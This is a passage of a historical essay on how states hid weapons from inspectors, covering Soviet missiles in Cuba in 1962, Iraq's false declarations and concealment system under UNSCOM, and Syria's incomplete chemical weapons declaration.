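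The first refugee may have seen something other than a missile. The CIA believed that the freighter *Omsk* had landed missile equipment at Mariel on 7 or 8 September. Statsenko, who was in Cuba to receive it, recorded that the *Omsk* unloaded at Casilda, on the south coast, on the 9th, and that no missiles reached Mariel until the 16th. If he was right, it's hard to see how a missile could have been in Havana on the 12th. The second sighting fits his dates well.

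The SA-2s were another clue, since they surrounded the areas where the Soviets were building launch sites. But Lehman described this pattern as visible "in retrospect", and he did not say that it had guided the analysts. Planners routed the flight of 14 October over San Cristóbal and also over an SA-2 site that seemed nearly operational, to find out whether more flights would be safe. McCone later denied that suspicion of missiles had determined the route, although San Cristóbal had been at the top of the target list. The pilot, Richard Heyser, took 928 photographs in six minutes.

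### At the launch sites

Secrecy had protected the missiles at sea, but it was of little use once crews began setting them up. An SS-4 launcher stood on a large concrete slab, surrounded by buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable. Crews could cover a missile with canvas, but its size and the arrangement of equipment around it were still visible.

Sharaf Rashidov, the Soviet politician who led the May delegation, had said that the missiles would blend in with Cuba's palm trees. Statsenko's men measured the groves and found about 50 trees per hectare, with crowns three or four metres across. Even if every crown were four metres across, the trees would cover only about one-sixteenth of the ground. According to *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), the survey officers warned their superiors, but the warning never reached Khrushchev.

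Other problems made the sites easier to see. Heavy rain and humidity ruled out the dugouts that Soviet troops normally lived in, so they put up tents, which Statsenko called one of the main signs that gave the sites away. The Cuban government limited the size of each site, which crowded the equipment together. Cuban troops were supposed to screen off every launch area but finished only one. Hansen writes that crews tried to hide the missiles from the air only after President John F. Kennedy revealed them publicly on 22 October, when they spread nets and daubed mud on the canvas.

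### What stayed hidden

Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, but the Americans still did not know everything he had sent. Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads were. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, photo-interpreters wrongly concluded that they were probably near Mariel. On the night of 26 October, Statsenko's men had moved some of the warheads 500 kilometres by road to the first regiment.

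The Soviet force also had short-range nuclear weapons that it could have used against American troops. Hansen cites a figure of 99 nuclear charges aboard one ship, the *Indigirka*, about two-thirds of all those sent to Cuba. Statsenko's division had only 36 warheads, so most of that cargo must have been for other weapons. During the crisis, the United States prepared to invade without knowing about these weapons or the true number of Soviet troops. The short-range weapons became public only in 1992, when the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov described them at a conference in Havana. Nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December 1962, and US intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

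## False and incomplete declarations: Iraq and Syria

The Soviet Union never gave the Americans a full list of what it had landed in Cuba. Iraq after 1991 and Syria after 2013 had to declare their weapons programs to inspectors, and both left out large parts. Inspectors then spent years trying to work out what was missing.

### How a false declaration works

A state that wants to keep a weapons program can seldom declare nothing, because foreign governments usually know about some of it. It is safer to admit what they already know and leave out the rest until caught. Iraq did this, in a pattern that Tucker called "cheat and retreat". According to a 1999 United Nations report, Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep prohibited weapons.

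In one small example, Iraq did not mention its purchase of four filling machines until UNSCOM presented evidence of it, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 10 April 1995. Such machines have many uses, but a weapons program needs them to load bacteria into bombs. Iraqi officials then said they had bought the machines for a pesticide project at Salman Pak, although they had never mentioned any pesticide work at that site. They added that bombs had destroyed the machines in the Gulf War. But Iraq had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none there.

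Iraq revealed little by acknowledging machines that UNSCOM already knew about. But it had now made two contradictory statements about Salman Pak, and UNSCOM had a record of both.

Inspectors can also test a declaration with a material balance, but a dishonest state can hide missing material by understating what it acquired or overstating what it used or destroyed. Foreign suppliers can often correct the figure for purchases. Use and destruction take place inside the country, so inspectors depend more on the state's own records and whatever physical remains they can find.

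### Ten scientists

Before July 1995, Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program and admitted only to a small military research project at Salman Pak. Iraq claimed that ten people had worked there until 1990 and had written ten basic papers on three kinds of bacteria.

UNSCOM noticed the lack of middle managers and eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. Iraq's false figure of ten may have described the program in its first year. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (11 October 1995) reports that Iraq later said ten people were working on biological weapons at the end of 1985.

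In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, interviews and foreign governments. According to FAS, it tried to account for the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, and the results strengthened its suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reports that UNSCOM had by then firmly concluded that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. Iraq submitted a new declaration in March 1995, but it was much the same, and UNSCOM thought it so far from the evidence that there was no point in starting to verify it.

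### The growth media

The strongest evidence concerned the growth media. Iraq's import agency for technical supplies had bought nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988, and UNSCOM had found all but about 17 tonnes in storage.

Iraq said the agency had bought the media for hospitals, which use them to identify patients' infections. But at the rate Iraq declared for all its hospitals, under 200 kilograms a year, 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years. The manufacturers guaranteed the media for only four or five years, and the hospitals would have used at most one tonne in that time.

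The packaging also did not fit Iraq's claim that the growth media were for hospitals. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospital laboratories normally receive them in packets of between 100 grams and 1 kilogram. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. A single large drum could have supplied every hospital in the country for six months, though most of it would have spoiled long before then. The shipment also lacked the media that hospitals used most, and the media it did contain were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism.

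Iraqi officials called the order a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM learned that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found further supplies in large packages. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small amounts through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two kinds of media only months after the other agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same kinds.

To explain where the 17 tonnes of media had gone, Iraq said that it had sent the drums to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the delivery records, after the Gulf War. According to the April United Nations report, Iraq claimed that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The hospitals that lost their supplies received no replacements, although 22 tonnes were still in storage. Tucker gives a different version, in which the media went to four regional clinics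 that all burned down, but nobody could check the deliveries in either version.

Iraq first produced documents to show that a health ministry store had received the media and sent some to regional centres. It later admitted that officials had "recreated" these documents, and said the originals were lost or destroyed.

UNSCOM had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the hospital story was false, but it could not tell from the balance alone what had happened to the missing media. Iraq could have used them to grow bacteria, hidden them, or let them spoil and thrown them away. In April 1995, UNSCOM concluded there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological agents.

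Inspectors had other evidence for the same conclusion. Iraq flatly denied trying to order strains of anthrax known to be suitable for weapons, but a foreign supplier confirmed that it had. Iraq had also lied on an import document about where it would install a fermenter that was really for Al Hakam. It did not produce the ventilation plan for one of that plant's laboratory buildings, saying that page of the plans was missing.

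### From the first admission to the defection

Iraq tried to get concessions in return for telling the truth. At the end of May 1995, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekeus that Iraq might settle the biological question in late June if UNSCOM first declared the missile and chemical investigations closed and the IAEA did the same for the nuclear one. Iraq hoped this would lead the Security Council to lift its economic sanctions.

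UNSCOM gave Iraq some encouragement but kept the investigations open. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June, it said that it had a good overall picture of the chemical program and had essentially finished accounting for the banned missiles. It was much less satisfied about biological weapons. Further documents sent by foreign governments since April had strengthened its suspicion that Iraq had made biological agents.

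On 1 July Iraq admitted in an oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons program and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting either into weapons. Butler (1998), in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*, attributed this admission to UNSCOM's evidence about the growth media. Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, was defending UNSCOM's record, but the dates support him. Aziz said instead that his government had found the June report positive enough. Both explanations can be true, because the evidence had made biology the main obstacle to ending the sanctions, and the report gave Iraq some hope that an admission would remove that obstacle.

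Iraq then prepared a written declaration. UNSCOM's experts read a draft in July and strongly advised Iraq not to submit it, because it seemed designed to hide both the filling of weapons and the role of the armed forces. They also suspected that Iraq had chosen its production figures to account for the missing growth media. Any material balance has this weakness, because a state that knows how much material is unaccounted for can invent a use for that amount.

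Iraq submitted the declaration anyway on 4 August. It also threatened to stop cooperating if the Security Council made no progress towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad. He arrived in Jordan on 8 August.

Within a week Iraq had withdrawn its threat and invited Ekeus back. Officials claimed that Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors without telling the rest of the leadership. On 17 August they told Ekeus to disregard the declaration they had given him less than two weeks before. Iraq had in fact filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. According to Iraq's new account, Al Hakam had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990 alone. UNSCOM warned that these figures came only from Iraq and that nobody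 had verified them.

### How much UNSCOM already knew

Iraq had admitted to its biological weapons program more than five weeks before Kamel left the country, and UNSCOM had published its main evidence in April. Popular accounts often credit Kamel with exposing the program, but he did not meet the inspectors until 22 August, five days after Iraq gave its new account. Iraq seems to have given that account because it feared what he might tell them.

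His departure still changed a great deal, especially in areas where UNSCOM thought it had nearly finished.

| Subject | UNSCOM's view in June 1995 | What came out after 8 August |
|---|---|---|
| Making biological agents | Iraq had probably done so; Iraq admitted it on 1 July | More agents and more sites |
| Filling biological weapons | A concern, but Iraq had not answered questions | Iraq admitted to 166 bombs and 25 warheads |
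| VX nerve agent | Some questions about Iraq's account remained | A much larger program that lasted until December 1990 |
| Long-range missiles | Accounting essentially complete | Iraq had secretly made engines and given false totals |

In March 1995, Iraq declared that it had made VX only in a laboratory, between April 1987 and September 1988, and had given up because the quality was poor. UNSCOM checked part of this account that spring. Iraq said it had buried one of the main ingredients in pits, and inspectors found the chemical in samples they took there. The pits were also roughly the right size for the declared amount. This part of the account was true, but Iraq's description of the program was false. Documents that UNSCOM obtained in August led it to conclude that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale.

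The amount of VX Iraq had made remained uncertain. In September Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had made 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient it used for VX, which was enough for about 90 tonnes of the nerve agent. By 1998 Iraq was declaring only 3.9 tonnes of finished VX, while UNSCOM's experts calculated that it had had ingredients for 200 tonnes. Their figure was the most Iraq could have made, not an estimate of actual production.

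Iraq also gave false missile figures, which had seemed even more reliable. It had imported 819 Scud missiles, and UNSCOM reported in April 1995 that it had accounted for them all. Iraq had said that it secretly destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but UNSCOM later learned that the real number was 83. It concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide missile tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. If a state fires a missile in a secret test and then lists it as destroyed, the total is still correct. UNSCOM had treated matching totals as good evidence that Iraq's account was true, even though Iraq had supplied some of the numbers.

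UNSCOM might have discovered much of this without the defection, because it was still questioning foreign suppliers. But that would have taken considerable time, according to a later United Nations report.

### The Haidar farm

On 20 August, at the end of his visit to Baghdad, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had told him a great deal but had given him no documents to support it. Shortly afterwards General Amer Rashid, a senior Iraqi official, suggested that Ekeus stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel.

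In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found papers, microfilm, computer disks, videotapes and parts of banned weapons. The IAEA described more than 100 metal trunks and boxes, as well as tonnes of metals. The boxes held over half a million pages. Most were about the nuclear program, but many dealt with missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

Iraq had claimed for years that it had ordered all such records destroyed in 1991. Its officials now admitted that the directors of weapons sites had received orders that summer to pack up their important documents and give them to the security services. They still said that Kamel had arranged this without the rest of the leadership knowing.

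UNSCOM found strong evidence against that story. According to FAS, overhead images showed nothing stored at the farm before Kamel fled, but a lot of activity the day after, including the delivery of containers. Other defectors told UNSCOM that the government had kept the papers at several places around Baghdad. Officials had apparently collected them and chosen which to hand over and which to keep. Iraq itself said it had burned some of the documents at another farm a few days before Ekeus's visit.

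Somebody in the Iraqi government had probably chosen what the inspectors would see, so the cache had some of the same weaknesses as a declaration. UNSCOM noticed that there were few records of production or foreign suppliers, and nothing from the headquarters of Iraq's arms industry or the Ministry of Defence archives. The papers were still far better evidence than Iraq's statements. Engineers had written many of them years earlier for their own use, and UNSCOM used them to prove that Iraq had lied about VX.

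### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus met Kamel in Amman, Jordan, on the evening of 22 August, with the nuclear inspector Maurizio Zifferero and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter, and Smidovich took notes. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records Kamel's most important statement: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons.

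Kamel did not claim that Iraq had given up its ambitions. He said it had kept blueprints, computer disks and moulds for making missiles, and that a special guard force was hiding two Scud launchers, one of them in pieces. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers but no missiles, Kamel replied that it was "the first step to return to production".

Kamel had run the weapons programs and should have known what had happened to them, but he was vague about dates. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then before the inspectors came, and then in the month they arrived. He also said that the VX program had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, but UNSCOM concluded from the documents that it had continued until the end of 1990. He doubted that Iraq had ever test-fired missiles with chemical warheads, though he said it might have happened once.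 The following month, Iraq admitted to three such flights.

On some points Kamel only agreed with what the inspectors told him. When he said there had been very few biological warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given him five days earlier. Kamel said yes, but his answer did not independently confirm Iraq's number.

His statement that the weapons were gone is harder to dismiss. He had broken with Saddam Hussein and said he would work against the government, so he had little reason to protect it. But claiming to have ordered the destruction made him look better to the people whose help he needed. UNSCOM could not accept his word without physical evidence or records, particularly after four years of false statements from Iraq. He turned out to be largely right, since searchers found no large stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

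Kamel said it was a joke to blame him for the concealment or to claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm. He had good reason to deny both, but the images of the farm support his denial that the documents were hidden there.

### A balance that never closed

The new disclosures did not give UNSCOM a complete account of the biological program. Iraq submitted another declaration in June 1996, and a panel of experts recommended rejecting it. A further version in September 1997 contained essentially the same information. In March 1998 experts from 15 countries discussed it with Iraqi officials in Vienna and found serious faults in every part.

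The growth media remained a problem. Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had not declared all its imports of yeast extract, an ingredient of the media. The missing amount was enough for three or four times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. Iraq replied that UNSCOM had confused the program's orders with those of a forensic laboratory, but Butler rejected this explanation. Even if he was right, the yeast extract showed only how much anthrax Iraq could have made if it also had enough working fermenters and time.

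By 1998 Iraq had lowered its count of bombs filled with biological agents from 166 to 157. These were R-400 bombs, a type Iraq had also filled with chemical agents. Factory records showed that workers had made 1,359 R-400s between June and September 1990. Iraq said it had delivered 1,242 and melted down the other 117 in 1991 without filling them. The numbers add up, but UNSCOM could not confirm that Iraq had melted down the 117 bombs or that production had stopped in September.

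Iraq often had no better evidence to offer. It said its production figures were estimates because it had destroyed the records in 1991. It supplied one page from a diary to show which agents had gone into which warheads. Another page contradicted the first, and Iraq said somebody had recently destroyed the rest of the diary.

UNSCOM had good reason to distrust these explanations, though a government that had lost its records could not have accounted for the missing supplies either. Some of those supplies had also become less dangerous with age. The manufacturers' guarantee on the 1988 growth media had expired by about 1993, so even if Iraq had hidden all 17 tonnes, they may have been of little use by the time Butler spoke.

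### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for President Bashar al-Assad's government to give up its chemical weapons. In October Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of these left the country by ship in June 2014.

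The OPCW doubted the declaration and formed a special team in April 2014 to check it. The team questioned officials, visited sites and took samples, and Syria began to change its account. In 2014 Syria admitted to a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans, and to laboratories it had left off its first list. Syria had also declared a production site but said it never made weapons there. The team concluded from samples and other evidence that Syria had made nerve agents at the site or loaded them into weapons.

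By the end of 2024 Syria had amended its declaration more than 15 times. The team had raised 26 issues, and 19 were still unresolved. These counts are a poor measure of how much was missing, since one issue might concern a single laboratory and another a large quantity of nerve agent. The OPCW said some of the open issues involved large amounts of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

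The team had much weaker powers than UNSCOM. It worked mainly through rounds of consultations, and from 2021 Syria delayed these for a long time by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts. Syria could also expect Russia to protect it in the Security Council, whereas Iraq had faced a council that was at first united and willing to threaten force.

But inspectors in Syria had a kind of evidence that UNSCOM lacked, because chemical attacks continued to kill people. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, nearly three years after the declared stock had left the country. Syria and Russia denied it. If the investigators were right, Syria had either kept some of its sarin or the ingredients for it, or had made more.

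The OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend its rights to vote and hold office. The penalty was the first of its kind in the OPCW's history, but it did not give inspectors any new access.

Access improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began work the next month. During 2025 they visited places Assad's government had never declared and interviewed people who had worked in its program. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have been connected to chemical weapons, while Syria had originally declared 23.

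A cooperative government could let inspectors in, but it did not necessarily know what Assad's officials had hidden, and some of those officials had fled. Israel had also bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in the days after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. In Iraq, too, the inspectors' best opportunity had come from a political break, when Kamel's flight frightened the government into releasing papers.

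The 17 tonnes missing from Iraq's accounts and the open issues in Syria's were not enough on their own to establish whether a weapon still existed. The sarin at Ltamenah was evidence that Syria still had some in 2017. UNSCOM never obtained comparable evidence that Iraq still had usable biological weapons after 1991, but it could not rule this out because Iraq had lied so often about the program and kept so few of its records.

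## Iraq's organization for hiding weapons from inspectors, 1991–1998

Iraq had to keep inspectors from finding what its false declarations left out. Officials decided what to keep, and soldiers and intelligence officers hid it. Iraq gave much of this work to the organizations that protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors later found it hard to tell whether those organizations were guarding weapons or the president.

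### A part to show and a part to keep

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, and Iraqi officials began hiding things almost at once. A document dated 4 April sets out ways to disguise the work of Al Atheer, a plant for designing and building a nuclear weapon. According to Butler, the orders came from a "high-level Committee".

That spring the president's office collected reports on the weapons the armed forces still had, and a high-level committee decided to show UNSCOM only some of them. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM later deduced from Iraq's choices that the policy was to hand over the least modern weapons, keep the equipment and technical papers needed to restart production, and hide the full size of the chemical program, including its work on VX.

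Iraq may have expected to keep up the concealment for only a few months. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam reasonably assumed that inspectors would make some visits, certify that Iraq had no banned weapons and leave.

### The calutron chase

David Kay led an IAEA team to Iraq in late June 1991. He had intelligence that Iraq was keeping calutrons, its magnetic enrichment machines, at a military base in Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. Iraqi officers kept the team out for three days, and by the time they opened the gate, the equipment was gone.

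On 28 June the team drove without warning to another military base, near Fallujah, and again the Iraqis refused to let it in. Inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by a different exit. Their colleagues chased the convoy by car and photographed the calutron parts on it, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The trucks got away, but Iraq could no longer deny that it had the equipment.

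Two days later, by its own 1996 admission, Iraq formed a High Level Committee to deal with the weapons and materials it had kept. Butler says Tariq Aziz chaired it. The Iraq Inquiry describes Aziz only as a member of the committee that had decided in the spring to hold weapons back, which may have been a different body. The Al Atheer document mentions a high-level committee almost three months before 30 June, so either Iraq had an earlier one or it gave UNSCOM the wrong date.

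On 7 July the committee decided to declare the nuclear program, and Iraq submitted a declaration that day but kept hiding much of its centrifuge work. UNSCOM understood that the committee also decided to secretly destroy weapons.

### The secret destruction of summer 1991

Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction only in March 1992. In June 1998 Butler gave the Security Council a table of what Iraq had originally declared and what it had kept back:

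| Weapons | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special warheads (for chemical or biological agents) | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Non-operational launchers | 5 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

The last column shows what Iraq kept after April 1991, not what it still had in 1998. Iraq said it destroyed these weapons in the summer of 1991, though it later admitted keeping some items until October. The launchers add up to the 19 that Iraq eventually declared, and FAS gives the same figures throughout. A copy of the table from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) is missing a row, which makes it look as if Iraq declared five chemical weapons instead of 38,000.

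Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted other parts in foundries and threw gyroscope parts, from the instruments that keep a missile on course, into rivers and canals. In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that "no written and no visual records were kept", because it had not foreseen having to prove the destruction.

Secret destruction let Iraq get rid of things that inspectors might find, as they had found the calutrons, without revealing how far its programs had advanced. Iraq acknowledged that it had chosen this method partly to hide its progress in building its own missiles. But Iraq also lost the best evidence that the weapons no longer existed.

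Iraq said it had blown up missile-engine parts at Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit, but when inspectors tried to measure what remained, they could account for only 12 of an estimated 100 tonnes. Iraq then said it had secretly dug up many of the parts in spring 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the ingots from this and four other rounds of melting, and could verify about 50 of 200 tonnes.

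Aerial photographs contradicted other parts of Iraq's story. Iraq said 15 special warheads had reached a site called Nibai on the night of 8 July 1991, and that it had destroyed them there the next day. A photograph from 9 July shows no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq also admitted that in 1992 it had planted pieces of conventional warheads where it claimed to have destroyed special ones. In August 1997 inspectors found fragments of special warheads in a pit Iraq had not declared. Iraqi officials said a farmer had dug up the fragments, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later they admitted the pit was a separate destruction site.

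These lies were about dates, places and quantities, and they don't show that Iraq had kept the weapons. Inspectors recovered thousands of pieces of destroyed missiles, and some of Iraq's statements turned out to be true. But without records, inspectors could not work out how many weapons might be left.

### Four days in a parking lot

Kay returned to Baghdad in September 1991 with an IAEA team to look for documents. On the 23rd the inspectors searched an office building and found records of the nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials took the papers that evening and gave back only some.

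The next day the team searched the headquarters of Petrochemical Project 3, Iraq's secret nuclear program, and this time refused to give up what it found. Iraqi guards would not let the inspectors leave with the papers, so 44 of them spent four days in the parking lot. They used satellite telephones to give interviews to journalists around the world, and the Security Council supported them. On 28 September Iraq let them leave with the documents, after they agreed to make a list of the papers with Iraqi officials.

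The papers showed that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon, which it had denied. Iraq seems to have guarded its remaining files more carefully afterwards. According to FAS, from September 1991 until August 1995 Special Republican Guard officers looked after the papers that later turned up at the Haidar farm.

### Who ran the concealment

The Special Republican Guard, a military force, guarded Saddam's palaces. Until 1996 it also had specific orders to help the Special Security Organization (SSO) hide weapons materials, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's programs after the 2003 invasion. Saddam formed the SSO soon after he became president in 1979. Its more than 5,500 staff mainly worked to uncover threats to him, and they watched army commanders and the other security services.

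Saddam's son Qusay took over the SSO in late 1991 or early 1992, when he was about 24. Hussein Kamel, who had run it in the 1980s, advised him until Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the two men had directed the deception of the UN together. Much of the group's evidence came from captured officials, and it warned that these officials often blamed people who were dead or abroad. Both Qusay and Kamel were dead by then, so the officials may have exaggerated the two men's role.

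UNSCOM's sources named a different man, the presidential secretary Abed Hamid Mahmoud, as the head of the operation. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), several sources had recently said that he chaired a small committee that made the main decisions. The committee directed a unit that moved and hid things, while the SSO helped run the unit and tracked the inspectors. This fits the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Qusay, though the president's son, had to report to Mahmoud until 2001.

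FAS's *Special Security Committee* describes a body of that name in the president's office, dating from 1996, with Qusay as deputy chairman. This may be the committee that UNSCOM's sources described. UNSCOM's own term, "concealment mechanism", covered the whole system of officials, guards, trucks and hiding places, and was not the name of any Iraqi body.

Iraq denied that any system had existed and blamed Kamel. By 1998 it had admitted only that members of the Special Republican Guard had played a minor part in hiding things in 1991.

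### Convoys and hiding places

One of those members was Major Izzadin al-Majid. In July 1991 his superiors told him to hide a shipment of missile parts and production tools at his villa in Abu Ghraib. The Special Republican Guard collected them in March 1992, the same month Iraq told UNSCOM it had destroyed everything it had kept. UNSCOM learned about the villa from other sources, and Iraq then said the shipment had come from Al Alam.

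Iraq had described ten truckloads of parts at Al Alam, but UNSCOM discovered that more than 100 vehicles had been there in the first week of July 1991. The vehicles stayed until July 18, and nobody destroyed anything there until July 22. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had taken away far more than it admitted, but did not know what the vehicles carried. Some may have held nuclear equipment that Iraq was about to declare, since they had arrived only days after the calutron chase.

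UNSCOM searched government offices around Tikrit for records of the convoy and found none. It did learn that convoys under the SSO's control could pass through road checkpoints without papers.

Before inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It then moved them between sites around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Iraqi officials claimed that the containers had stayed at Taji, near Baghdad, the whole time. UNSCOM found no sign of them at the factory there in 1994, but 20 containers appeared in mid-1995.

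### Watching the inspectors

The people moving this equipment needed to know where inspectors would go next. Inspectors assumed Iraqi intelligence had bugged their hotel rooms and offices. Iraqi intelligence could also listen to supposedly secure telephone calls and obtain faxes that inspectors sent between Baghdad, New York and Vienna. By early 1998, Iraq knew UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence.

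UNSCOM responded by planning sensitive inspections in small groups outside Iraq. Inside the country, inspectors wrote notes to one another instead of naming a target aloud. They could also watch Iraq's reactions from the air, using a U-2 from August 1991 and helicopters from June 1992. If vehicles left a nearby base soon after a team reached a gate, analysts could look for them in the photographs.

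### Inspecting the concealment system

After Kamel's defection, Iraq said all concealment had ended. But in November 1995 UNSCOM learned that Iraq was secretly importing guidance equipment for long-range missiles, with help from Iraq's general intelligence service, the Mukhabarat. UNSCOM decided to investigate the organizations that had hidden weapons as well as look for the weapons.

During the first of these inspections, in March 1996, Iraq refused access several times. In June inspectors faced long standoffs outside more sites, and U-2 photographs showed vehicles moving at SSO and Special Republican Guard bases. Ekeus and Aziz reached an agreement on 22 June. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq promised access to all sites and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, but the obstruction continued.

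UNSCOM searched 17 sites in March 1997 for links between the Special Republican Guard and concealment, and found nothing banned. In August and September, convoys again moved in response to inspections. On 29 October Iraq imposed conditions on UNSCOM's work that UNSCOM (1998) called unacceptable. In January 1998 Iraq stopped another investigation into concealment after one day. Inspectors later gained access to the presidential sites, where they took samples and used radar to look underground.

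Inspectors had more success with documents. In March 1998 a team obtained a paper from a factory that had made missile launchers. At a meeting in February 1993, the factory had promised to send papers about UNSCOM's work to "alternative sites" or destroy them. Iraq had claimed that the factory had handed over all its missile papers by the autumn of 1991.

In July 1998, inspectors at the Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a record of the chemical weapons Iraq had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials immediately seized it from the chief inspector, but team members had noted some of the figures. Iraq had apparently used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared using. If the record was right, those bombs were unaccounted for.

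The Iraqi government argued that UNSCOM was pursuing an unproven theory. Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998), in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, told the Security Council that UNSCOM's concealment investigators had alleged a hidden force of up to 25 missiles. They said that inspectors had also searched a church and a monastery near Baghdad for nuclear material. The searches had found nothing and, in their view, had only damaged relations and increased the threat of war. Some of the intelligence was extraordinary. According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM had received detailed information that Iraq was hiding three nuclear weapons that lacked only their cores of bomb material. Iraq had not let UNSCOM inspect for them.

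On 5 August 1998 Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament work, which the Security Council called a "totally unacceptable contravention of its obligations", according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*.

### The spying dispute

From 1996 UNSCOM teams also carried radio receivers to hear how Iraqi security forces reacted to inspections. UNSCOM could not decode and translate everything it recorded, so it relied on friendly governments for help. In January 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to place listening devices in Iraq and gather intelligence. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government.

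Iraq made a broader accusation in *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, complaining that inspectors had used their powers to collect information about universities, schools and factories. UNSCOM had good reason to visit universities and factories with dual-use equipment. The radio recordings were harder to defend, because a listener might learn both where a truck was going and where Saddam was staying from the same conversation between two SSO officers. UNSCOM had no control over how a government used the recordings.

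UNSCOM had already lost its access by the time the story appeared. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Their targets included SSO and Special Republican Guard buildings. The inspectors left before the bombing, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999, according to a United Nations list of resolutions. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors directly, instead of borrowing them from governments, to make the new body more independent.

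### Weapons or the president's safety

UNSCOM believed the concealment system was probably still guarding banned weapons or documents. Iraq had lied about its weapons until 1995 and had given no evidence that it had stopped hiding them, and UNSCOM kept receiving reports of hidden material. Its former deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, told Washington File (2002), a US government news service, that the security services around Saddam's inner circle seemed to run the concealment.

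Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, argues that by the late 1990s Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to protect those services and, through them, Saddam himself. A common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect he still had weapons, so they would be afraid to attack. On Koblentz's account, Saddam had a reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no weapons to hide and gained nothing from his enemies' suspicion.

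The convoys are weak evidence for UNSCOM's view, because security officers would also move files, equipment and people if they were only protecting Saddam. Suppose an analyst first considers the two explanations equally likely, and expects convoys in 90 percent of cases where the officers were hiding weapons and 80 percent of cases where they were only protecting Saddam. Seeing a convoy would then raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 to only 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but to tell the two explanations apart, UNSCOM would have needed evidence that was much more likely under one than the other.

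Saddam had reason to be afraid. In June 1996, the month of the standoffs outside Special Security Organization and Special Republican Guard sites, his security services were breaking up a coup plot backed by the CIA. He could reasonably suspect that Americans on the inspection teams would help the next plot.

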